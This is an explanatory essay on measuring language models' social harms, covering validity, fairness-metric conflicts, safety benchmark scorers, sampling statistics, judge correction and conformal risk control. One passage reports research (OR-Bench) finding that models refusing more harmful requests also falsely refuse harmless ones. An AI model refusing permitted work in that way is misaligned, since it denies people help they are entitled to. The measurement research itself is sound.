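In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide measurement into four levels. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a term such as "demeaning text". The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition of the term, including the signs that count as evidence of it. The *measurement instruments* are the tools for finding and adding up those signs, such as instructions for human annotators, classifiers and scoring rules. The *measurements* are the numbers these instruments produce.

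Their main example is close to hateful content. A team wants to know how much of a model's output demeans social groups. It first picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people. It then looks in linguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark demeaning text, such as comparing a group to animals, to objects or to a disease. Annotators count each pattern in each reply, and the score is the sum:

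D = n(animal) + n(object) + n(disease) + …

A company that wants a violation rate needs one more rule, for example that any reply with D of at least 1 is a violation:

violation rate = replies with D ≥ 1 ÷ replies tested

Counting the replies that contain demeaning phrases can rank models differently from counting the phrases themselves. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 replies. Ten of the first model's replies contain one demeaning phrase each, and two of the second model's replies contain ten each. The first model has the higher violation rate, 1 per cent against 0.2 per cent, but the second produces twice as many demeaning phrases. Which model is worse depends on whether the harm comes from encountering any demeaning text or from the amount of it, which cannot be determined from the data.

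Wallach and colleagues want teams to finish defining a harm before they build instruments to measure it, partly so that more people can debate the definition. Few people outside engineering can inspect a classifier, but a disabled person can read a list of patterns and object that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". According to the paper, this objection came up in the team's own work. Paid annotators for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping, worked from little more than a broad definition and had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

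After building the metric, the team has to check it. Nobody has a list of correct answers for a contested concept, so Wallach and colleagues, like Jacobs and Wallach before them, use seven kinds of evidence.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | How a metric for demeaning text could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The metric looks reasonable | The list of patterns omits common slurs |
| Content | The definition and scoring cover the important parts of the concept, and nothing else | A software bug leaves one pattern out of the sum |
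| Convergent | Results resemble those of validated metrics for the same concept | A good classifier for the same patterns gives very different scores |
| Discriminant | Results differ from those of metrics for other concepts | The score rises with any angry or negative text |
| Predictive | Results predict related facts outside the metric | The score is no higher when prompts mention the groups |
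| Hypothesis | Results fit what people already know | The score has no relation to user complaints, though demeaning text often causes them |
| Consequential | Using the metric has acceptable effects | The company suppresses replies that help members of the groups write about their own lives |

A metric passes these checks to a degree, and only for a given use. A score that works for customer service may fail for a history tutor, whose pupils need to read and discuss demeaning propaganda.

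### The case for numbers

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022), an earlier paper from IBM Research, makes a practical case for measurement. Organisations often have to judge a model that someone else built, without its records or access to its developers, but they can still test it. Measurements also let a buyer compare every model on the same terms. The paper recommends using them alongside qualitative methods.

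They use refrigerator regulation as their model of a mature system. American law limits how many kilowatt-hours a year refrigerators and freezers of various capacities may use. The limits belong to a larger system of test procedures, labels and reviews that took decades to develop. Proposals for regulating AI in 2022, by contrast, mostly specified processes for companies to follow and document, and set no required values for metrics.

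To be useful in such a system, they argue, a risk metric should have five properties:

- **Reliable:** it gives the same value if the system has not changed, whoever does the measuring. If chance plays a part, testers repeat the measurement and report the average and spread.
- **Valid:** it measures the concept of interest.
- **Significant:** a difference between two models' scores reflects a meaningful difference in risk.
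- **Applicable:** it works for different types of model, so that people can compare them.
- **Monotonic:** if a model improves on the risk in question, its score improves too.

Significance is the hardest of these to achieve for social harms, and it is where the comparison with refrigerators is weakest. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in every kitchen. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that temperature scales have physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water, while most safety scores have nothing similar. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm. The comparison holds better for procedure. A limit based on a standard test can remove wasteful refrigerators from the market even though no laboratory can reproduce how often each family opens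 the door.

Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, explain that many assessors stop at "low, medium or high" because they rarely understand either the system or its effects on different users well enough to say more. Jenkins and Nericcio suggest narrowing the question until people agree on what a good outcome is, for instance from medicine in general to one type of skin cancer with a known effect on life expectancy. They would then report several measures of human welfare side by side on a "Human Impact Scorecard". Narrowing the question is good advice for anyone writing a guardrail, but it produces many small metrics, and somebody still has to decide which of them can stop a release.

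### Hateful content: who or what does the scoring

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so most tests of harmful content use another AI model as the scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, examined how much the choice of scorer matters. They took five benchmarks that draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has its own prompts and its own scorer, which consists of a judging model, its instructions and its scale. They ran all the prompts through 13 openly available models and gave the same replies to all five scorers.

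The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97 per cent of the replies to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers rated about 45, 35, 29 and 12 per cent of the same replies as unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench's, which has the strictest evidence standard of the other four, requires specific harmful details. A company with a limit of 20 per cent could therefore pass or fail on the same replies, depending on the scorer. A scorer that stays near 100 per cent also fails the test of monotonicity, because a model could improve considerably before its score changed.

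Overall, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. This held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. The choice of test also changed the models' safety ranking. The safest and least safe models stayed roughly in place, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

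Agreement between benchmarks was among the lowest for hate, harassment and violence. Model rankings in this category had an average correlation of only 0.39 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Within a single benchmark, the hate ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the rankings on other harms. A model's hate score was therefore a better guide to its scores for other harms on the same benchmark than to its hate score on another. Fraud rankings were much more consistent between benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.84, but their correlation with rankings on other harms was nearly as high, at 0.81. The benchmarks may mostly be measuring how willing a model is to comply with any harmful request. The researchers matched categories by their labels, so some of the disagreement about hate probably comes from prompts about different things.

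Even a well-chosen scorer gives the violation rate on test prompts, which differs from the rate in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model from Anthropic. The model refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and a similar share, 95.1 per cent, of those involving hate or toxic language. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05 per cent of queries, and hate or toxic requests 0.14 per cent. The estimated rates of harmful replies are therefore 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 100,000 queries, for self-harm, and 0.049 × 0.0014, or about 7 in 100,000, for hate. The formula assumes that every reply other than a refusal is harmful and that the model refuses real requests as often as test ones. The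 conversion is rough, but it accounts for how often people make each kind of request.

### Unequal treatment: why fairness metrics conflict

Piorkowski and colleagues counted more than 70 fairness metrics. Three of the best known apply when a system sorts people into two categories. Suppose a council uses a language model to decide which benefit claims to check manually for errors.

- *Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of claims from each group.
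- *Error-rate balance* requires it to make mistakes at the same rate in each group, both in flagging correct claims and in missing incorrect ones.
- *Predictive parity* requires a flag to be right equally often in each group.

If errors are more common in one group than in the other, the model generally cannot satisfy even the last two together, although all three sound fair. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 claims from group A contain errors, as do 100 of 1,000 from group B. The model finds 80 per cent of the errors in each group.

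| | Group A | Group B, with predictive parity | Group B, with error-rate balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct claims flagged | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 5% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Share of all claims flagged | 20% | 10% | 12.5% |

With predictive parity, an honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to be checked as one in group B. The council can remove that difference by flagging 25 more honest people in group B, but then a flag against someone in group B is wrong more often. Demographic parity would require 200 flags in each group, and since group B has only 100 incorrect claims, at least half of its flags would be against honest people.

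The conflict follows from the definitions. If *p* is the share of claims in a group that contain errors, *v* is the share of flags that are right and *t* is the share of errors the model finds, then the share of correct claims it flags is

f = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × t

If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the model's flags are never wrong or it finds no errors.

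This conflict became famous through COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high score was right equally often for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides held different views of fairness. One wanted the burden of mistakes to fall equally, and the other wanted a score to mean the same thing whoever received it. Further data analysis could not settle the dispute, because choosing a metric meant choosing between those values. Putting the dispute in mathematical terms also made it harder for defendants to take part.

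Both sides also relied on COMPAS's definition of reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily, a system can satisfy either metric and still be unfair.

Chatbots seldom sort people into piles, so testers usually compare the replies that different groups receive. In the Canadian study of newcomers, for example, the ratio between the two groups' average suggested salaries was about 0.7. The American four-fifths rule for hiring uses a similar ratio. But identical treatment is sometimes the harm. A chatbot that gives a citizen and a visa holder the same reply about Universal Credit achieves perfect parity and endangers the visa holder. For advice, a better metric is the gap in correctness:

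gap = share of correct replies to group A − share of correct replies to group B

Some popular bias tests may not measure bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines BBQ, which asks questions about ambiguous situations. In one item, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct response is that the text does not say. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across 53 models, rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. A rising BBQ score may therefore just mean that a model reasons better, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

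In another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model uses details such as sex, race and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and is scored on demographic parity. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may give more unequal answers and get a worse score. That penalty would be reasonable if the model were setting salaries, but it makes little sense if the model is helping a sociologist.

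### False statements

To score falsehood, a tester can split a reply into separate claims and check each against a trusted source, such as official guidance. If *T* claims are true and *F* are false, then

false-claim rate = F ÷ (T + F)

If the metric is the share of claims that are false, a reply with nine true claims and one false one scores 10 per cent. Adding ten unnecessary true claims lowers the score to 5 per cent without removing the mistake. A better metric for a guardrail is usually the share of replies that contain at least one false claim serious enough to change what the reader does. The tester also needs a rule for claims that the source does not cover. If she drops them from the count, nothing the model says on those subjects can count against it.

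The rate also misses omissions, such as the missing visa condition in the Universal Credit reply. To catch that failure, the tester has to write down in advance what a good reply must include:

omission rate = required facts missing ÷ required facts

The Canadian vaccine test used a list of required facts, which were the standard vaccines. Experts have to write such a list for every question, and it has to vary with who is asking.

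Neither rate measures the harm itself. Weidinger and colleagues define misinformation harm partly by its result, that people come to hold false beliefs, and that depends on the reader. They cite research in which people more readily believed false information in video than in text, so two products with the same false-claim rate could mislead very different numbers of people. An experiment can measure this by showing the reply to one random group and not to another:

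effect on belief = share who believe the claim after the reply − share who believe it without the reply

It costs far more than an automatic check, and researchers have to correct the false beliefs afterwards. A company might reasonably run it on a few serious falsehoods and use the false-claim rate for everything else.

### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

This harm is the hardest of the four to measure, because it is a change in a person that may take months. Time spent is an unreliable proxy, though the company already records it. A housebound man who talks to a chatbot for two hours a day may be better off for it, while someone who uses it for 20 minutes may have stopped confiding in anyone else.

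A more direct definition might include distress when the chatbot is unavailable, turning to it instead of friends, and failed attempts to cut down. A questionnaire could score each sign from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 12. Lonely people may be more likely to choose such a product in the first place, so the company should compare changes over time with those in a similar group, ideally one chosen at random:

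effect = (after − before) for users − (after − before) for the comparison group

If the average score rises from 3 to 6 among users and from 3 to 4 in the comparison group, the effect is 2 points. An average can hide a few badly affected people, so the limit should probably apply to the share of users whose score passes some level. Weidinger and colleagues also recommend studying effects of this kind over time. They mention a hypothesis that isolation caused by heavy technology use may appear only between sessions, when conversation logs would not capture it.

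Before release, the company can only test for model behaviour that might encourage dependence. It could write 1,000 conversations in which a user mentions seeing friends or taking a break, and count the replies that discourage either. The count would be a usable measure of the model's behaviour, but not of how many users become dependent.

A metric for a social harm may conflict with other metrics. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of replies to American teenagers with mental health problems, and one of its five measures rewards "alliance building", which includes empathy and understanding. These qualities are good in a reply to a frightened teenager, but they may also keep her coming back to the chatbot instead of seeing a counsellor. A company that measured only the quality of single replies would not learn whether this was happening.

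The same benchmark combines failures with severity and estimated use. In cases of attempted suicide, it gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 times the potential harm of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both gave inadequate replies 12.5 per cent of the time. The difference comes from the estimate that 59 per cent of the teenagers use OpenAI's product and 3 per cent use Anthropic's. A public health agency might want the total, because it shows where most of the harm could be. The failure rate is a fairer basis for a release limit, because a company could exceed a limit on total harm just by having more users.

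### How good the existing tests are

These problems are common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions contested. Only 53 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Most of the benchmarks concerned abilities such as reasoning. The figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

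Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent reported mainly a pass or fail rate, and 81 per cent tested only for known risks in predefined ways. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Since risk combines likelihood and severity, most of the benchmarks could at best help estimate likelihood. 68 per cent relied on single exchanges, which would miss anything that builds up over a conversation.

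Desai and colleagues tested validity experimentally with 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 for the main analysis. If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Tests of abilities generally did, but tests that shared a safety label, such as bias or refusal, often correlated weakly or even negatively. In a comparison across three concepts, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did. For race and gender bias, results for different groups within one benchmark agreed more closely than results for the same group across benchmarks.

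Weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that "bias" may cover several different things, each of which deserves its own test. This suggests giving a guardrail metric a narrow name. "Share of replies that suggest lower-paid jobs to Filipino applicants with the same experience" is clumsy, but two testers would probably get similar answers. Some safety tests also did well. OR-Bench, which measures false refusals, matched other tests of false refusal much better than it matched tests of ability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

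### Which harms get tested

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations of social harm that existed by October 2023 and found large gaps. Most evaluations tested the model's output, and few studied users or society. About three quarters covered text, only four covered audio, and none covered video. Many of the 83 tests of stereotyping and other representational harms covered the same few traits, such as skin colour and binary gender, and left out age, religion, disability and social class. The survey is now three years old, and many tests have appeared since.

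For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers, and interviewed ten people who work for developers. They scored each source on seven social-impact topics, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, because developers got a zero for every topic they left out, while the team found outside studies by searching for each topic. The scores also measure only detail, so a detailed report of an invalid test would score well.

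Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention. Interviewees said this was because it is easier to define and because companies fear for their reputations. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reporting on environmental costs fell from an average of 2.25 across four models in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 across 11 models in the same quarter of 2025. One interviewee said that companies leave the subject out because they don't want to look bad. Reporting on bias also declined for much of the period but recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter studied.

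A limit needs a number, so gaps in the available data affect which guardrails are possible. Outsiders can send prompts to a model and count the hateful replies, but they can't know how much electricity its training used or what the people who labelled its data were paid unless the developer tells them.

### Harms that no test of the model can measure

Some harms have no usable model-level metric because they depend on how thousands of organisations use the model. Effects on jobs are the clearest example. One law firm may use a model to replace junior staff while another uses the same model to take on more clients, and testing the model with prompts can't show which will happen. Researchers instead forecast which occupations are exposed, measure productivity at companies that adopt the tools, and study employment afterwards. These studies usually cover a whole technology or industry, so they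 seldom give a developer a figure that would justify holding back a particular model.

Harm to public debate is also hard to measure. A test can count false or one-sided replies, but even if every reply is accurate, people may start to write and think more alike because they all consult the same few systems. Researchers can look for such effects in surveys of trust and polarisation or in the variety of published writing. A staged release gives better evidence because they can compare places that have the product with places that do not yet have it. Even then, an election or a war during the trial could easily influence public debate more than the chatbot does.

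For the environment, the usual proxy is energy, and the first step is simple:

carbon emissions = electricity used × emissions per unit of electricity

Training that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours causes 50 tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 50 kilograms per megawatt-hour, and 500 tonnes on one that emits 500 kilograms. To calculate emissions, the developer therefore needs to know where the computers are, but an interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some compute providers won't give even a postcode. An emissions figure also leaves out local effects. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of data centres that use nearby water for cooling. Assessing that effect requires a study of the site.

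Developers could still set limits for some of these harms if the limits apply to something other than the model. A developer could cap the electricity used in a training run, or end its contract with any supplier that pays data labellers less than a local living wage. Auditors would check meter readings and payslips, which are much easier to interpret than a toxicity score.

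## What a passed test shows

Suppose the health chatbot from the earlier example gives 20 unsafe replies to its 10,000 test questions. It has met the limit of 1 in 500 on those questions. Another 10,000 questions from the same nurses might have produced 14 unsafe replies, or 27. Sampling error is the difference between the rate in a sample and the rate in the whole population it represents.

Chance matters most when a product is close to its limit. A chatbot whose true unsafe rate is exactly 1 in 500 would pass this test about 56 per cent of the time. The chance of passing falls to about 19 per cent at a true rate of 1 in 400, and to about 4 per cent at 3 in 1,000. If the company wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a chatbot that is at the limit, it has to lower the pass mark from 20 unsafe replies to 12.

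### How many prompts a claim needs

A confidence bound is the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with a test result. If a tester finds *k* violations in *n* independent prompts, the 95 per cent upper bound is the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer violations would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts out of *n*. If the tester finds no violations, only the first term remains:

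(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that a violation rate is below 0.1 per cent, the tester therefore needs at least 2,995 clean prompts, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is no greater than 0.05. If she allows some violations, she needs more prompts.

| Violations allowed | Prompts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
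| 5 | about 10,500 |

The smallest test takes the least effort, but it often fails models that meet the limit. A model with a true violation rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would fail about 78 per cent of the time by producing at least one violation in 2,995 prompts. The tester also has to choose a row before she starts. If she plans to allow no violations, finds one and then extends the test to 4,700 prompts, she has given the model two chances to pass.

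When a test produces plenty of both passes and failures, a simpler formula works. The standard error, which measures how much a rate typically varies from sample to sample, is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a regulator requires acceptable answers to 90 per cent of 1,000 prompts, a kind of pass mark found in Chinese rules. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is exactly 90 per cent passes about half the time. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. To cut this model's chance of passing to 5 per cent, the regulator must raise the pass mark by 1.645 standard errors, to about 91.6 per cent. A model with a true rate of 92 per cent would then fail about 30 per cent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, a pass mark of 90.5 per cent would be enough to hold the first model's chance of passing to 5 per cent.

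The 5 per cent applies to one attempt. A developer that kept retesting the 90 per cent model on fresh prompts would have a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten tries, so a guardrail should include a limit on the number of attempts. The chance that a model which passed is safe also depends on how many bad models developers submit, so 95 per cent confidence does not mean a 95 per cent chance that the model is safe.

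### Rates and counts

A violation rate of 0.1 per cent over a million relevant conversations a day means 1,000 violations a day. A clean test of 3,000 prompts cannot distinguish a product that causes nearly that many from one that causes none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that people query language models billions of times a day. At a million queries a day, a violation rate of one in a million would produce an average of one harmful reply a day, with about a 63 per cent chance of at least one on any given day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million prompts with no violations.

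If a developer halves its violation rate while its traffic quadruples, each conversation becomes safer and the number of violations doubles. A company that cares about the count can work backwards from it:

threshold = tolerable number of violations ÷ expected number of relevant conversations

If the health company could tolerate 10 missed emergencies a month and expected 100,000 urgent questions, its threshold would be 1 in 10,000, and it would need about 30,000 test questions with no failures. It would also have to lower the threshold whenever its audience grew.

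### Three conditions for a certificate

All these calculations assume that the prompts are a random sample from some population. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) made random sampling central to their criticism of the EU's draft AI Act. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against thresholds set in advance, but the three objected that the draft specified no level of quality and never mentioned random sampling.

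In ordinary software, a person writes the function and can sometimes prove it correct, but in machine learning an optimisation process adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can predict the result from the process. A model may handle three or four inputs properly and fail on another that lies among them. The only way to learn how often it fails is to draw cases at random from its intended use and count the failures, much as researchers measure the effect of a drug in a randomised trial.

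From this they derive three conditions for trusting a system's function:

1. a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random samples from it;
2. minimum performance requirements, based on an analysis of the risks;
3. a statistical test of those requirements on independent random samples.

The third condition rules out permanent test sets. If a certificate depends on a fixed list of questions, information about the list can leak into training through the data or the engineers' knowledge. The model then scores well on the list without improving elsewhere. Nessler and colleagues therefore want testers to draw the sample after training ends. They also argue that a "representative" training set does not make a model fair, because the optimisation does not give every example equal influence, so fairness, like accuracy, has to be tested in the finished model.

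One of the three, Thomas Doms, ran AI services at TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company that sells audits of this kind. The company therefore has a commercial interest in mandatory testing, but the statistical argument holds regardless of who makes it.

TÜV AUSTRIA began developing an audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which covers secure software, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part has 13 sections, from defining the use case to monitoring and handling failures after release.

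The catalogue divides the definition of the domain into three parts. First, the developer describes how cases arise in practice and where the system will operate. Second, the developer specifies technical requirements for the inputs, such as camera resolution. Third, the developer gives a procedure for drawing independent samples, detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. Developers then derive minimum performance requirements from the business case, the law and a risk analysis. Some desired qualities, such as whether a user can stay in control of the system, are assessed qualitatively.

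Auditors must also control the error across all the requirements. If a system were exactly at the limit on 20 independent requirements and the auditor tested each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of wrongly passing at least one would be 64 per cent. A standard correction divides the 5 per cent by 20. The auditor then needs about 5,990 clean prompts for each requirement, instead of 2,995, to show that a violation rate is below 0.1 per cent.

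Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes they have found in audits. Some test sets were too small to support a conclusion. Some developers had put images from the same video into both the training data and the test data. Others had trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant to sell it across Europe. A system that passes the audit receives a certificate that it meets TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue. The certificate is not part of an accredited scheme and does not count as the formal assessment that the AI Act requires.

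### Defining the uses of a foundation model

The catalogue suits one of its own examples, a camera that looks for scratches on metal parts. A foundation model has no comparable domain, since its users decide what it is for. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Nessler and colleagues argued that a tester can sample typical first prompts and check whether the replies are accurate or discriminatory, but can hardly predict what a user will obtain by rewording a request each time the model refuses. Such a user deliberately chooses unusual inputs, so a random sample of ordinary prompts reveals little about how the model will respond to them. Nessler and colleagues suggest a narrower requirement that a tester could check, that an assistant should not drift into unethical content when nobody has asked for it.

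Even when users are cooperative, what they type after the first prompt depends on what the model has just written, so conversations recorded with one model are not a representative sample of the conversations people will have with its successor. The tester has to let real or simulated users talk to the new model.

A developer with a product already in use could define the domain by a procedure, such as "one conversation drawn at random from last month's records". This meets the demand for a repeatable sampling recipe, at least for anyone with access to the records. But the sample would cover only last month's users, and it would leave out products that other companies build on the model and whose records they keep private. It may also contain almost none of the cases that matter. If 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a migrant asking about benefits, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about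 one.

Testers can fix this by sampling the important cases separately. If they want an overall rate, they can weight the results by how common each kind of case is. This works for uses that someone has identified. A foundation model can therefore meet the first condition for particular uses, such as urgent health questions from adults in Britain, and a deployer with a narrow product can meet it for the whole product. But everything that people do with a foundation model is not a defined population, so a confidence bound on a single violation rate for all of it means very little.

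### Errors that a larger sample leaves in place

**The judge makes mistakes.** When an AI model scores the replies, let *s* be the share of violations that it catches and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then

observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and a tester who knows *s* and *f* can recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the bias can raise or lower a model's score. If a judge accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, it overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75 per cent and understates it when the true figure is higher. They estimate the judge's two error rates from replies that people have also labelled, use those rates to correct the score, and widen the confidence interval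 to account for uncertainty in the estimates.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same idea into a pass mark. They first convert the limit *L* into the rate *r* that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin for chance:

r = f + (s − f) × L

pass mark = r − 1.645 × √[ r(1 − r)/N + L² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ ]

*N* is the number of replies that the AI judges, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe replies that people have labelled. In one illustration, Feng and colleagues use a limit of 25 per cent, so a few false alarms matter little. They matter much more for the health chatbot, whose limit is 0.2 per cent. Suppose its judge flags 90 per cent of unsafe replies and 1 per cent of safe ones, and the company estimated these rates from 100 unsafe and 1,000 safe replies. With 10,000 test questions, *r*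 is 1.18 per cent and the pass mark is 0.63 per cent. Even a chatbot that gave no unsafe replies would usually fail, because the judge would flag about 1 per cent of its replies.

For a limit this low, the doctors would do better to read every reply the judge flags, only about 120 in all. That removes the false alarms, though the company would still have to estimate how many unsafe replies the judge misses. Any such correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often on the tested replies as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the two can introduce a bias that the paper's own diagnostic checks would not detect. This could happen if a new model wrote more politely than the old one and the judge mistook politeness for safety.

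**The prompts are not independent.** Testers often write a few templates and fill them with different names or places. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each adds little information. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 3,000 prompts from 100 templates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about 440. A clean result would then support a claim of less than about 0.7 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent.

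Asking the same question repeatedly creates a similar problem. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a technical publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Repetition measures accuracy on the fixed set precisely, but it cannot make up for having too few questions. NIST recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to one question. It found that a group of AI models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning problems, but answered individual questions much more consistently in one set than in the other.

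A system can have a high average score and still fail on an entire group. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a factory in which 80 per cent of the metal parts are blue and the rest are red. An inspection system that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one scores 80 per cent on a random sample, but 50 per cent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

The health chatbot could pass in the same way. If 500 of its 10,000 questions came from people with limited English and all 20 unsafe replies went to them, the rate for this group would be 4 per cent, which is 20 times the limit. To show that the group's rate is below 0.2 per cent, the company would need about 1,500 questions from the group with no unsafe reply. It would need another 1,500 or so for each additional group it wanted to protect, so testers rarely cover many groups well.

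**Use changes after release.** Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe replies to 0.1 per cent of questions about strokes and 1 per cent of questions about meningitis. If 5 per cent of urgent questions concern meningitis and the rest concern strokes, the overall rate is 0.145 per cent, within the limit. During an outbreak, the share of meningitis questions might rise to 30 per cent, which would raise the overall rate to 0.37 per cent even though the chatbot is the same. The company could catch this by recording the mix of questions and recalculating the rate each week, but it would still miss a kind of question that was absent from the test.

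### Conformal risk control

A company with an adjustable run-time filter can use test data to choose the cutoff as well as to judge the result. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name, is a method for choosing it with a mathematical guarantee. For the health chatbot it would work as follows:

1. The company takes a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. Here, a higher λ means that the filter blocks more replies.
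2. It defines a loss for each case, with a known maximum *B*. The loss is 1 if the user sees an unsafe reply and 0 otherwise, so *B* is 1.
3. It collects *n* calibration cases, has the doctors label them, and calculates the average loss R(λ) at every setting.
4. It picks the least cautious setting for which

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The second term treats the unseen case as if it had the worst possible loss, and this small penalty is what makes the proof work for a sample of any size. With 10,000 questions and a limit of 0.2 per cent, the company can accept at most 19 unsafe replies. The cutoff of 0.5 in the earlier example let through 20, so it misses by one, and the company would have to try something slightly stricter. With fewer than 499 calibration cases, no setting could qualify even if every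 reply were safe.

The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration samples the company might have drawn, so the particular filter it ends up with may exceed the limit. That is why this method accepts 19 unsafe replies, while the test with 95 per cent confidence accepts only 12. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to keep the share of tumour pixels that a medical system missed below 10 per cent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

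The method also makes three assumptions. The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, which in practice means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. The loss must have a maximum, and it must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. A filter that only blocks replies meets this last condition, but one that rewrites them may not, for instance if a stricter setting deletes a crisis helpline number. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to such cases by requiring stability instead, which roughly means that adding or removing one case should barely affect the result.

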